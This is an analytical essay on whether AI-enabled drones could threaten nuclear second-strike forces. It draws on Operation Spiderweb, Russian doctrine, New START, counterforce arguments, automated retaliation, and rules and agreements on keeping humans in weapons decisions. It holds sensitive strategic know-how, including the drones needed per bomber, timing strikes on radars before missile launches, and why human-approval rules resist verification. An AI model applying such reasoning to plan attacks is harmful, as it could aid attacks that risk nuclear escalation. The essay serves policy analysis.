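If a country has 60 bombers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, three bombers would survive on average. The attacker would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of destroying all 60.

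The table also gives a rough count of the drones needed for each bomber. If each drone has a one-in-ten chance of destroying its target, close to Spiderweb's record of about 12 aircraft for 117 drones, an attacker needs 29 drones for a 95 per cent chance of destroying one bomber.

| Chance of destroying each bomber | Bombers expected to survive, out of 60 | Chance that none survives | Drones per bomber if 1 in 10 succeeds | Drones per bomber if 1 in 2 succeeds |
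|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% | 22 | 4 |
| 95% | 3 | 5% | 29 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% | 44 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% | 66 | 10 |

At Spiderweb's success rate, a 99 per cent chance of success against each of the 60 bombers would require 2,640 drones, more than 20 times the 117 that Ukraine launched. If half of the drones succeeded, 420 would be enough. Better guidance could therefore make such an attack feasible for a large covert operation, although smuggling 420 drones past the police would still be much harder than smuggling 117.

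Each bomber that survives a strike could do enormous damage. CSIS's figures for Russia imply about nine warheads for each bomber with a nuclear role, so three surviving bombers could carry about 27. Ground crews would have to load the warheads first, because Russian bombers don't normally fly with live nuclear weapons, and a second wave of drones might arrive before they finished.

These calculations assume that each bomber's fate is independent of the others', which is unrealistic because bombers on the same airfield share the same guards, weather and lorry driver. If the 60 bombers stood on five bases, and the attack on each base had an 80 per cent chance of going as planned, all five attacks would succeed only about a third of the time. An average of 12 bombers would survive even if every drone that arrived destroyed its target. If each bomber under attack also had a 5 per cent chance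 of escaping, the chance of destroying all 60 would fall to about 1.5 per cent.

The attacks on the five bases may not be independent of each other either. If the only risk were that police would discover the whole plot, all five attacks would succeed 80 per cent of the time and all five would fail otherwise. An attacker prepared to gamble would prefer those odds, but failure would also reveal the plan to the victim. Spiderweb's burnt lorry was an independent failure, because it stopped the attack on one base while drones still took off near the other four.

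An attack on a small nuclear power has to succeed at fewer sites. If the country has two bases and the attacker has the same 80 per cent chance of success at each, both attacks succeed 64 per cent of the time. That chance may be high enough to frighten the country's leaders if they have no submarines at sea and their mobile launchers stay in their garages.

### Launch on warning and shared systems

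*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars then confirm where the missiles are heading. Officers pass the report to the leader, who has to decide before the silos are hit whether to launch. Launch on warning makes a disarming strike much harder, because an attacker who aims at silos may hit empty ones, but a leader may also start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

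The time available to respond depends on how long the missile takes to arrive. A missile fired between Russia and the United States takes about 30 minutes. Pimpale writes that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If detecting the attack, confirming it and reaching the leader take eight minutes, there are 22 minutes left to decide and launch in the first case and two in the second.

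Drones released beside a base do not appear on the early-warning system. They would hit the bombers before anyone could consider launching on warning, but the silos would remain intact, and the leader could take hours or days to decide how to respond. The decision to retaliate is therefore less urgent after a surprise drone attack on bombers alone than when missiles are heading for the silos.

A more dangerous plan would use drones against the radars and communications minutes before missiles arrived. The victim would lose part of its ability to confirm the attack when it most needed to. But the attacker would have to time this precisely, because hitting the radars too early would alert the victim, and satellites might still detect the launches. The loss of a radar could also convince frightened leaders that missiles were coming when none were.

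Many warning and command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Captain Connor Bergin calls this entanglement in a 2025 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*. An attacker may blind a radar to help its bombers in a conventional war, and the radar's owner may mistake this for the start of a nuclear one. In May 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian radars built to detect nuclear launches. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been preparing a nuclear strike, but the United States was supporting it. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that Russia's response could be "asymmetrical" and that Washington was underestimating it.

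An attacker could sincerely regard an aircraft as a conventional target while its owner regarded it as part of the nuclear force. Digi24's *Mitul bombei atomice*, a Romanian report, cites Ukrainian estimates that some of the planes hit in Spiderweb had a role in nuclear command and control. The A-50 radar planes are the most likely candidates, but CSIS describes their work as spotting Ukrainian aircraft, missiles and drones and directing Russian planes.

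Bergin recommends building separate command systems for conventional and nuclear forces, so that a state could attack the conventional systems without seeming to threaten the nuclear ones. This would be expensive, and some governments may prefer the overlap because an enemy might hesitate to attack a radar that has a nuclear role.

### Russia's doctrine and its restraint after Spiderweb

Russia has published the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. The current list is in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024. Besides ballistic missile launches and attacks with weapons of mass destruction, it includes three conditions that a drone attack might meet:

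- actions against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces";
- conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus;
- reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border.

The last two conditions go further than the 2020 doctrine. Russia previously reserved nuclear weapons in a conventional war for threats to "the very existence of the state", according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Its earlier condition about detected launches covered only ballistic missiles, according to Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish research institute PISM interpreted the new text mainly as an attempt to intimidate NATO and did not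 expect it to make nuclear use in the war more likely.

Experts disagree about whether Spiderweb met any of these conditions. CSIS says it met the one about disrupting a nuclear response. Podvig argues that the attack could not justify nuclear retaliation, because it threatened neither Russia's sovereignty nor its ability to strike back. His reading fits the text better, since the condition concerns the effect on Russia's nuclear response, which the loss of a dozen aircraft barely affected. The border condition also fits poorly, because Spiderweb's drones took off inside Russia. But none of the conditions obliges Russia to act. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the document lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of their use among its principles.

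Russia's public reaction was muted. Putin told President Trump that he would respond, and Ryabkov urged Washington and London to stop further escalation, but CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear force posture. According to CSIS, Moscow also reacted mildly in 2023, when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones, but reacted much more strongly when it saw Western help. In November 2024, after Ukraine had struck targets in Russia with Western missiles, Russia fired a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. Russia's doctrine also makes this distinction, treating an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

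Starchak concludes that attacks like Spiderweb will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional conflict. He reasons that Russia's bombers had in effect become conventional weapons through years of use in Syria and Ukraine. Podvig adds that Ukraine seems to have chosen its targets carefully and spared the Tu-160s, which Russia had reportedly not used against Ukraine. He accepts that this may be partly luck, since a lorry bound for the Ukrainka bomber base burned on the way.

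*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Kritik Bakış's reprint of a Foreign Affairs article, argues more broadly that nuclear threats are becoming less effective at preventing conventional attacks. Countries may therefore have to rely more on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that its attack would fail. Digi24's summary of the argument also cites Iran's attacks on Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

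Anatol Lieven, a scholar of Russia, objects to treating Russia's restraint as proof that it is bluffing. In a passage quoted in *STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), he complains that Western commentators mock Russia for not retaliating against NATO, then call its limited acts of sabotage unprovoked when he thinks they are warnings. Even if he is wrong about the sabotage, Russia's restraint so far is weak evidence of what it would do if the United States, or an attacker it could not identify, seemed about to destroy most of its force. Russia held back after an attack by a non-nuclear neighbour that destroyed a small part of that force.

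### Whether a treaty kept the bombers in the open

Soon after Spiderweb, many commentators blamed arms control for leaving Russia's bombers exposed. *START missile treaty exposed Russia’s nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) claimed that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, required Russia to keep the bombers outside, where satellites could see them.

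The *New START Treaty* did not require countries to keep their bombers in the open. It banned concealment that would stop one side from checking the other's forces by satellite, but the same article exempted "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". Podvig says this exemption covers hangars, and that a bomber had to stand in the open only when a country wanted to show that it had scrapped the plane.

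Two other facts weaken the claim further. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, more than two years before the attack. The treaty also names only the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 as Russian heavy bombers, so it did not restrict the Tu-22M3s that burned at Belaya.

The treaty may still have encouraged parking bombers outside. The EurAsian Times' *“Sitting Ducks” For Ukraine!* says that this was never an explicit requirement but became usual practice, partly because it made verification easier. The treaty also confined deployed bombers to air bases, which made them easier to locate. Washington might not have accepted a thick concrete bunker as an "environmental" shelter, though nobody seems to have tested this.

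Starchak gives better reasons for the missing hangars. Russian planners assumed that fear of nuclear retaliation would protect the bombers, and officers disliked hangars because they slow take-offs and tie aircraft to particular bases. The defence minister did not promise shelters until July 2024. Days before Spiderweb, officials showed him a model of a partly open fabric shelter, which would not have stopped a drone.

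Russia has since been building protective shelters at airfields other than its main bomber bases. In July 2025, satellite images showed 10 earth-covered bunkers, 12 concrete shelters and eight hangar-like structures at the Khalino airfield near the Ukrainian border, with more under construction in Crimea, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases After Ukraine's Spider's Web Drone Strikes* (2025). PBS News' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and that Moscow said it would keep to the limits as long as Washington did. Starchak worries that Russia might make up for lost bombers by adding missiles that nobody can inspect, so an attack that leaves a country able to retaliate could still contribute to an arms race.

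### The case that AI could threaten second-strike forces

The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy predates the recent advances in AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made it in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) and in a shorter version for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles undermine hardening, better sensors undermine hiding, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

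By their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. Firing one of the 2017 warheads at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 missiles. Firing two at each silo would leave two missiles on average, with a 13 per cent chance of leaving none, and firing three would raise that chance to 82 per cent. These last figures again assume that the warheads fail independently, and that the missiles are still in the silos when the warheads arrive.

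They note that American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors would now make the search easier. They add that submarines have not always been as safe as people assume, since at times during the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, and weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so. Their policy conclusions, including that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising, have drawn more criticism than their figures on accuracy. Carr and MacDonald, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that many technologies are improving, but that this doesn't prove a dramatically new era has begun or that arms racing is nearly inevitable.

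Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, brings AI into the argument. He lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at the same time:

1. prevent the victim from launching on warning;
2. find and destroy its submarines;
3. find and destroy its mobile launchers;
4. destroy all of its silos;
5. shoot down the missiles that survive;
6. overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

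If the six requirements were independent, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one would meet them all only 53 per cent of the time. But Pimpale notes that the requirements can partly replace each other, because good missile defences make up for failing to destroy some weapons.

Pimpale's main claim is that deterrence has held because meeting these requirements was too expensive, and that AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. Missile defense is a losing investment if it takes a 10-million-dollar interceptor to stop a 1-million-dollar missile, but the advantage would shift to the defender if AI cut the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars and the rival had no such AI. A country with a large lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and dense networks of satellites to look for submarines and launchers. More accurate warheads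 could also have much smaller yields. Pimpale suggests that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order it.

The tenfold saving is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. Even if AI made all of that free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of today's total, so the total would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that much of the price of components is engineering work too. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over 100,000 dollars but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth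 of parts. That argument may be right for equipment built in small numbers, but it is less convincing for large quantities of fuel, metal and explosives.

Small attack drones hardly appear in his plan, which relies on missiles, satellites and interceptors to do the disarming. Uncrewed vehicles matter mainly under water, where they would follow submarines. Spiderweb supports a different worry from his, because the success of cheap quadcopters against parked bombers is not evidence that anyone can find a submarine.

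### The limits of submarine detection

Radar satellites can detect the faint surface wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves, but only under certain conditions. According to Pimpale, satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither method works well through sea ice, and Russian submarines can patrol under the Arctic ice.

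Pimpale also concedes that satellites can reveal a submarine's position only temporarily. A submarine moving quietly at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres after one hour, and about 11,000 after six. He expects underwater drones to solve this problem by following each submarine continuously, but such drones currently have trouble operating on their own. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) similarly argues that AI could help sift large amounts of data for launchers and submarines, but that a disarming strike requires locating every target at once, in real time.

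False contacts would make the search harder. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so if the software mistook a wave, a whale or a ship's wake for a submarine once in every million square kilometres, each sweep of the oceans would produce about 360 false contacts. That is far more than the number of missile submarines any country has at sea. The attacker would have to check every contact before striking, and following false ones would tie up drones.

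### What the defender can do

Defenders can use the new technology too. A submarine's owner can change its routes, send out decoys that sound like it, and hunt the drones that follow it. Peck reports that the US Navy wants ways to hide the sounds, chemicals and other signals its submarines give off, and to disrupt AI-enabled surveillance of its nuclear sites. Owners of mobile launchers can build dummies and move the real launchers at unpredictable times. Bergin recommends deception and drone defences for bombers.

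Pimpale discusses three more drastic options for the weaker side. It can build more silos, submarines and launchers, but if its rival leads in AI, each silo might cost more to build than to destroy. It can try to stop the rival from gaining that lead by sabotaging AI training or even bombing data centres, though bombing would be a preventive attack and would probably start a war. Or it can seek a treaty, though the leading country would have little reason to sign one.

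Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous long before any state is able to carry one out. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, in The New Republic, quotes a warning from John Shanahan, a retired American general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, that AI-enhanced tracking of nuclear forces could make states doubt their ability to retaliate and so raise the incentive to strike first. American officials have given rivals some grounds for this fear. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, said it would include "left of launch" attacks, which aim to stop missiles before they take off. Russia and China jointly objected. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could bring arms races, riskier postures and shorter response times even if deterrence survives.

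### Non-nuclear disarming strikes as a source of stability

A short paper on the Royal Australian Air Force's website proposes that non-nuclear disarming strikes, made faster and more accurate by AI, could deter aggression without threatening humanity's existence. It calls the result "mutually assured debilitation", in which each side would know that starting a war could leave it unable to fight.

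Weapons that could disarm an enemy are attractive because a war that destroyed bombers and radars would be far less terrible than one that destroyed cities. But mutually assured destruction relies on weapons such as missile submarines, which deter because they can still retaliate after their country has suffered the worst attack. A disarming weapon is most useful before the enemy has fired, so two countries armed mainly with such weapons would both gain by going first.

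The proposal could work if both sides' disarming weapons were very hard to destroy, as widely scattered long-range drones would be. Attacking early would then not save either side from being crippled. But a nuclear-armed country that was losing its missiles to conventional weapons might fire the rest while it still could, and calling the strike non-nuclear would not reassure its leaders.

### Automating nuclear retaliation

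A government that expects to have no time to decide may be tempted to automate its retaliation. In 2019 the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should develop its own version of the Soviet Dead Hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect states that doubt the survival of their second-strike forces to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. If so, fear of a disarming attack could lead states to automate retaliation even if such an attack were not feasible.

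Automation might also make threats more believable. A leader who promises nuclear retaliation may lose the nerve to order it, but an automated system could launch without an order. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat meant to keep NATO from helping. Some of the threats involved an automated launch system and others left the decision to people. All three surveys gave at least some evidence that the automated threats were more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. Automated threats also increased the public's support for military spending, and they made the public, but not the politicians, more inclined to believe that nuclear weapons would go off by accident. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings do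 not mean states should build such systems.

The surveys measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, and real leaders might discount a claim of automation they couldn't check. The danger of error is easier to show. If a system had a one in 100,000 chance each day of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 10 per cent. Nobody could confirm from experience that the daily risk was that low, because there have been no real nuclear attacks of this kind to train or test the system on. Horowitz and his co-authors add that an enemy can fool machine-learning systems with false data. In 2019 they considered these systems too immature for nuclear operations. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that humans should keep control of early warning until engineers solve such problems.

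Automated retaliation can't make up for bombers that drones have already destroyed. It helps only if the missiles survive and the leaders don't. Drones with ordinary explosives could not produce the signs of a nuclear explosion that a system like Dead Hand is built to detect, but they could cut its link to the leadership. Only the sensors and one official in a bunker would then be left to prevent a mistaken launch.

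## Rules and agreements meant to keep humans in the decision

Most rules on human control of weapons cover the choice of a target. Few cover a leader's decision to go to war or use nuclear weapons, though that decision matters more for a preemptive attack.

| Rule or agreement | Whom it binds | Decision it protects | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Building, fielding and using weapons that can choose targets | 2023 text is the latest public one; a new text is overdue |
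| Anthropic's contract terms | The Pentagon, if it accepts them | Use of one company's AI in fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon refused; Anthropic sued |
| Text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Up to 128 states, if it becomes binding | Choosing targets | Due by 2028, legal form undecided |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nobody in law | Using nuclear weapons | A political statement, with no means of checking it |
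| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Nobody in law | Starting "major military actions" | Known mainly from one American official |

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy defense secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

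The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander who sends 50 drones to one airfield for an hour, with orders to hit any bomber there, might meet the standard without seeing any of the targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase in its 2023 rewrite of the document without clearing up its ambiguity. The rewrite expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

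The senior review also has exemptions, including one for operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack. An American base could therefore let a machine fire at incoming drones without that review, which makes sense if the crew has only six minutes.

The directive applies only to the Defense Department. It does not bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *new us policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out. This gap matters because intelligence services (Ukraine's SBU and Israel's Mossad) ran the two best-known attacks with smuggled drones.

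The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) lists systems that are not weapons among its exclusions. That probably leaves out targeting software such as Maven, although Maven can affect what commanders strike more than the guidance in any one missile does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then have to test and review that software as it does weapons.

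President Trump's June memorandum, *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), set a 90-day deadline for a new edition and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had apparently not published an update by late November.

AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that respect the chain of command. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, is more permissive about future autonomy. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

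The Pentagon is also short of people to oversee AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show that any particular weapon went unchecked.

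Congress could put limits into law. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed either.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic refused, and it sued after Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage American systems.

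The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into wider policy. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law-firm summary, the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Contracts must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use.

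The government is reasonably concerned that a commander in the middle of a war can't depend on software its maker might switch off, and that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. But a restriction that both sides accept before signing a contract is different from a shutdown during a battle. The Pentagon can refuse the terms and buy from someone else, and a company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets has good reason to say so before the sale.

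Even if Anthropic won, little would change for drones. The military used Claude inside Maven, and other companies can build the small recognition models that cheap drones carry, so one supplier's refusal would not stop a state from making its drones autonomous.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its protocols cover specific types, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible text before the members' Review Conference in November 2026, but left open whether it would be binding.

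At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and because the Convention works by consensus, a single objection can block a decision.

Russia also slowed the talks by objecting to the agenda on the first day and demanding that the European Union and other observers speak only in one session at the end of the week, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. Several formal meetings were cancelled as a result. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

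The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years preparing an "instrument". The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called it a missed opportunity.

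The ICRC has the clearest proposal for what binding rules should contain. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. For all others, it would limit which types of target they can attack, and where and for how long they can operate, and it would require a way to switch them off.

These rules might still allow an autonomous attack on a bomber base. A bomber is a military object, an airfield has clear boundaries, and a short attack would meet a time limit. Operators would have to be able to stop the drones, and they would still have to consider ground crews and any civilians nearby. The ICRC wrote its proposal mainly to protect people from targeting errors by machines, and it would do much less to protect an air force.

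The positions of other states are less clear. Antena 3 lists China, Iran, Ukraine and the European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also says that four NATO members, Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, preferred a non-binding agreement. Both could be true if those four would still have accepted a protocol. China's support may mean little, because in earlier talks it suggested banning only weapons that met a very narrow definition, one condition being that nobody could stop them once they had started.

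### The case against binding rules

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC replies that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will hit or when. A soldier who drops his rifle to surrender becomes protected within seconds, and a machine may not recognize the gesture. This makes the case for new law strong for weapons that target people, but weaker for weapons that target equipment such as parked bombers, which can't surrender.

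A second objection is military disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A drone that must wait for approval cannot strike once the enemy jams its link, so an army that followed the rule could lose to one that ignored it. A treaty binding both sides would reduce this problem, but only if each could trust the other to comply.

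An agreement to keep humans in the decision would be hard to trust because compliance is difficult to verify. If a drone can't attack until its operator presses a button, an engineer could remove that step with a software update without changing how the drone looks. Inspectors could check a thousand drones and have their findings made outdated by an update the next day. Compliance with nuclear arms control was easier to verify because countries could count bombers and missile silos in satellite images.

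Supporters of such rules can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states have largely obeyed even though it has no inspections. But armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, whereas jamming makes autonomy more valuable every year. Records of who approved each attack could help investigators afterwards, though a government could forge them.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. At the UN General Assembly in October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC, so such talks would probably attract many governments. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and the states most able to attack each other's nuclear forces might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still make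 these weapons less acceptable and harder for other states to buy.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't define control or include a way to verify it, and it allows AI in early warning and planning. An official who launched missiles because software wrongly reported an attack would still formally be a human in control. Russia, which inherited the Dead Hand system, was not part of the statement.

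After Xi met Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They planned a dialogue on AI for November. A headline linked in a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), suggests that the dialogue had begun by 11 November. Neither government has said publicly whether a military drone that attacked by mistake would count as an AI incident.

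Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, this goes further than the Lima statement because it includes conventional attacks. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the White House had not released its own account by 20 November.

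Neither side has defined "major". A president who orders a thousand drones to attack and lets them choose their own targets has been involved in the decision, so the understanding might permit the kind of attack that worries strategists. In Geneva that same week, the American delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but still would not accept a binding treaty.

### Spiderweb under these rules

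Ukraine says a person flew each of the 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb. A rule requiring human approval of every target would therefore not have prevented the attack. The ICRC accepts that software may help a weapon navigate as long as a person chooses the target and orders the strike. Ukraine could support a protocol in Geneva without giving up attacks of this kind. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) says Ukraine did support one, or was at least willing to.

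An approval rule might make a future attack easier to stop, depending on when approval is required. If a person must approve the target in the last seconds, the drone needs a working link, which the defender can jam. If approval before launch is enough, the rule barely helps the defender, because bombers stay in place and planners can assign one to each drone the night before.

Requiring human approval would also do little to limit the size of an attack. If half of the drones succeeded, 420 drones would give an attacker a 99 per cent chance of hitting each of 60 bombers. At ten seconds each, one person would need 70 minutes to approve all the drones, but 12 people could do it in the six minutes before the drones arrived. Requiring a pilot for every drone would be a real obstacle, since the attacker would need 420 pilots, but that rule would be much stricter than the ICRC's proposal.

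Rules requiring human approval are more useful against accidental escalation, because a person might notice a machine's mistake before the weapon fires. A hurried review makes that less likely.

### Measures aimed at stability

Other measures are meant to make a first strike less tempting or a false alarm less dangerous, whether a human or a machine chooses the targets. Several Cold War measures could serve as models. CNA reports that, according to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington and Beijing will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but it is not yet clear whether the plan will include any such measures.

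**Putting nuclear command systems off limits.** States could promise not to attack each other's early-warning radars, nuclear command posts and the links between them. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement from 1988 that covers nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of those sites every January. Such a promise would help protect a leader's ability to decide by protecting the information the decision depends on. Violations would also be easier to detect than a change in a drone's software, because an attack on a radar leaves visible damage.

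Deciding which systems belong on the protected list is difficult because many warning and command systems also serve conventional forces. Bombers would be even harder to include. Ukraine would hardly have agreed to spare aircraft that were firing missiles at its cities just because those aircraft could also carry nuclear weapons. A short list of systems with almost no conventional use would be easier to accept, but it would not protect bombers.

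Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline is useful after a strike by unidentified drones, when the victim may be about to blame the wrong country, but a denial alone would change little. Suppose the victim is 70 per cent sure that its rival is responsible, and that an innocent rival would certainly deny it while a guilty one would deny it nine times out of ten. After a denial, the victim should still be about 68 per cent sure.

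Evidence would help much more. If an innocent rival could produce convincing proof half the time, and a guilty one could fake it one time in 20, receiving such proof would cut the victim's suspicion to 19 per cent. A hotline therefore works best if officials agree beforehand on what they would share, such as flight records or the serial numbers of missing drones. It also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

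Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give each other at least a day's notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. States could also give notice of large drone exercises and routine bomber dispersals, so that rivals are less likely to mistake them for preparation to attack. But no government would give notice of a secret attack, and an attacker could announce an exercise as cover.

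Limits on stationing long-range drones near a border would give the country on the other side more time to respond. A LUCAS drone takes more than four hours to cover 500 kilometres, which could be enough time to move bombers that are ready to fly. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres is a partial precedent. A ground-launched LUCAS, with a range of 718 kilometres, would probably have met the treaty's broad definition of a cruise missile. The treaty ended in 2019.

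Inspectors would find drones much harder to count than the missiles covered by the 1987 INF Treaty, because a LUCAS drone fits on a lorry and many factories can build something similar. The limits would also not stop attackers from smuggling quadcopters to within a few kilometres of a base, which is already illegal.

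## When these capabilities are expected

People who argue about when autonomous drones will arrive are often predicting different events. At least four need separate dates:

- a drone selects and hits a target with no further human action;
- an armed force fields such drones in large numbers;
- a coordinated strike by such drones cripples a major conventional force;
- a strike disarms a nuclear power.

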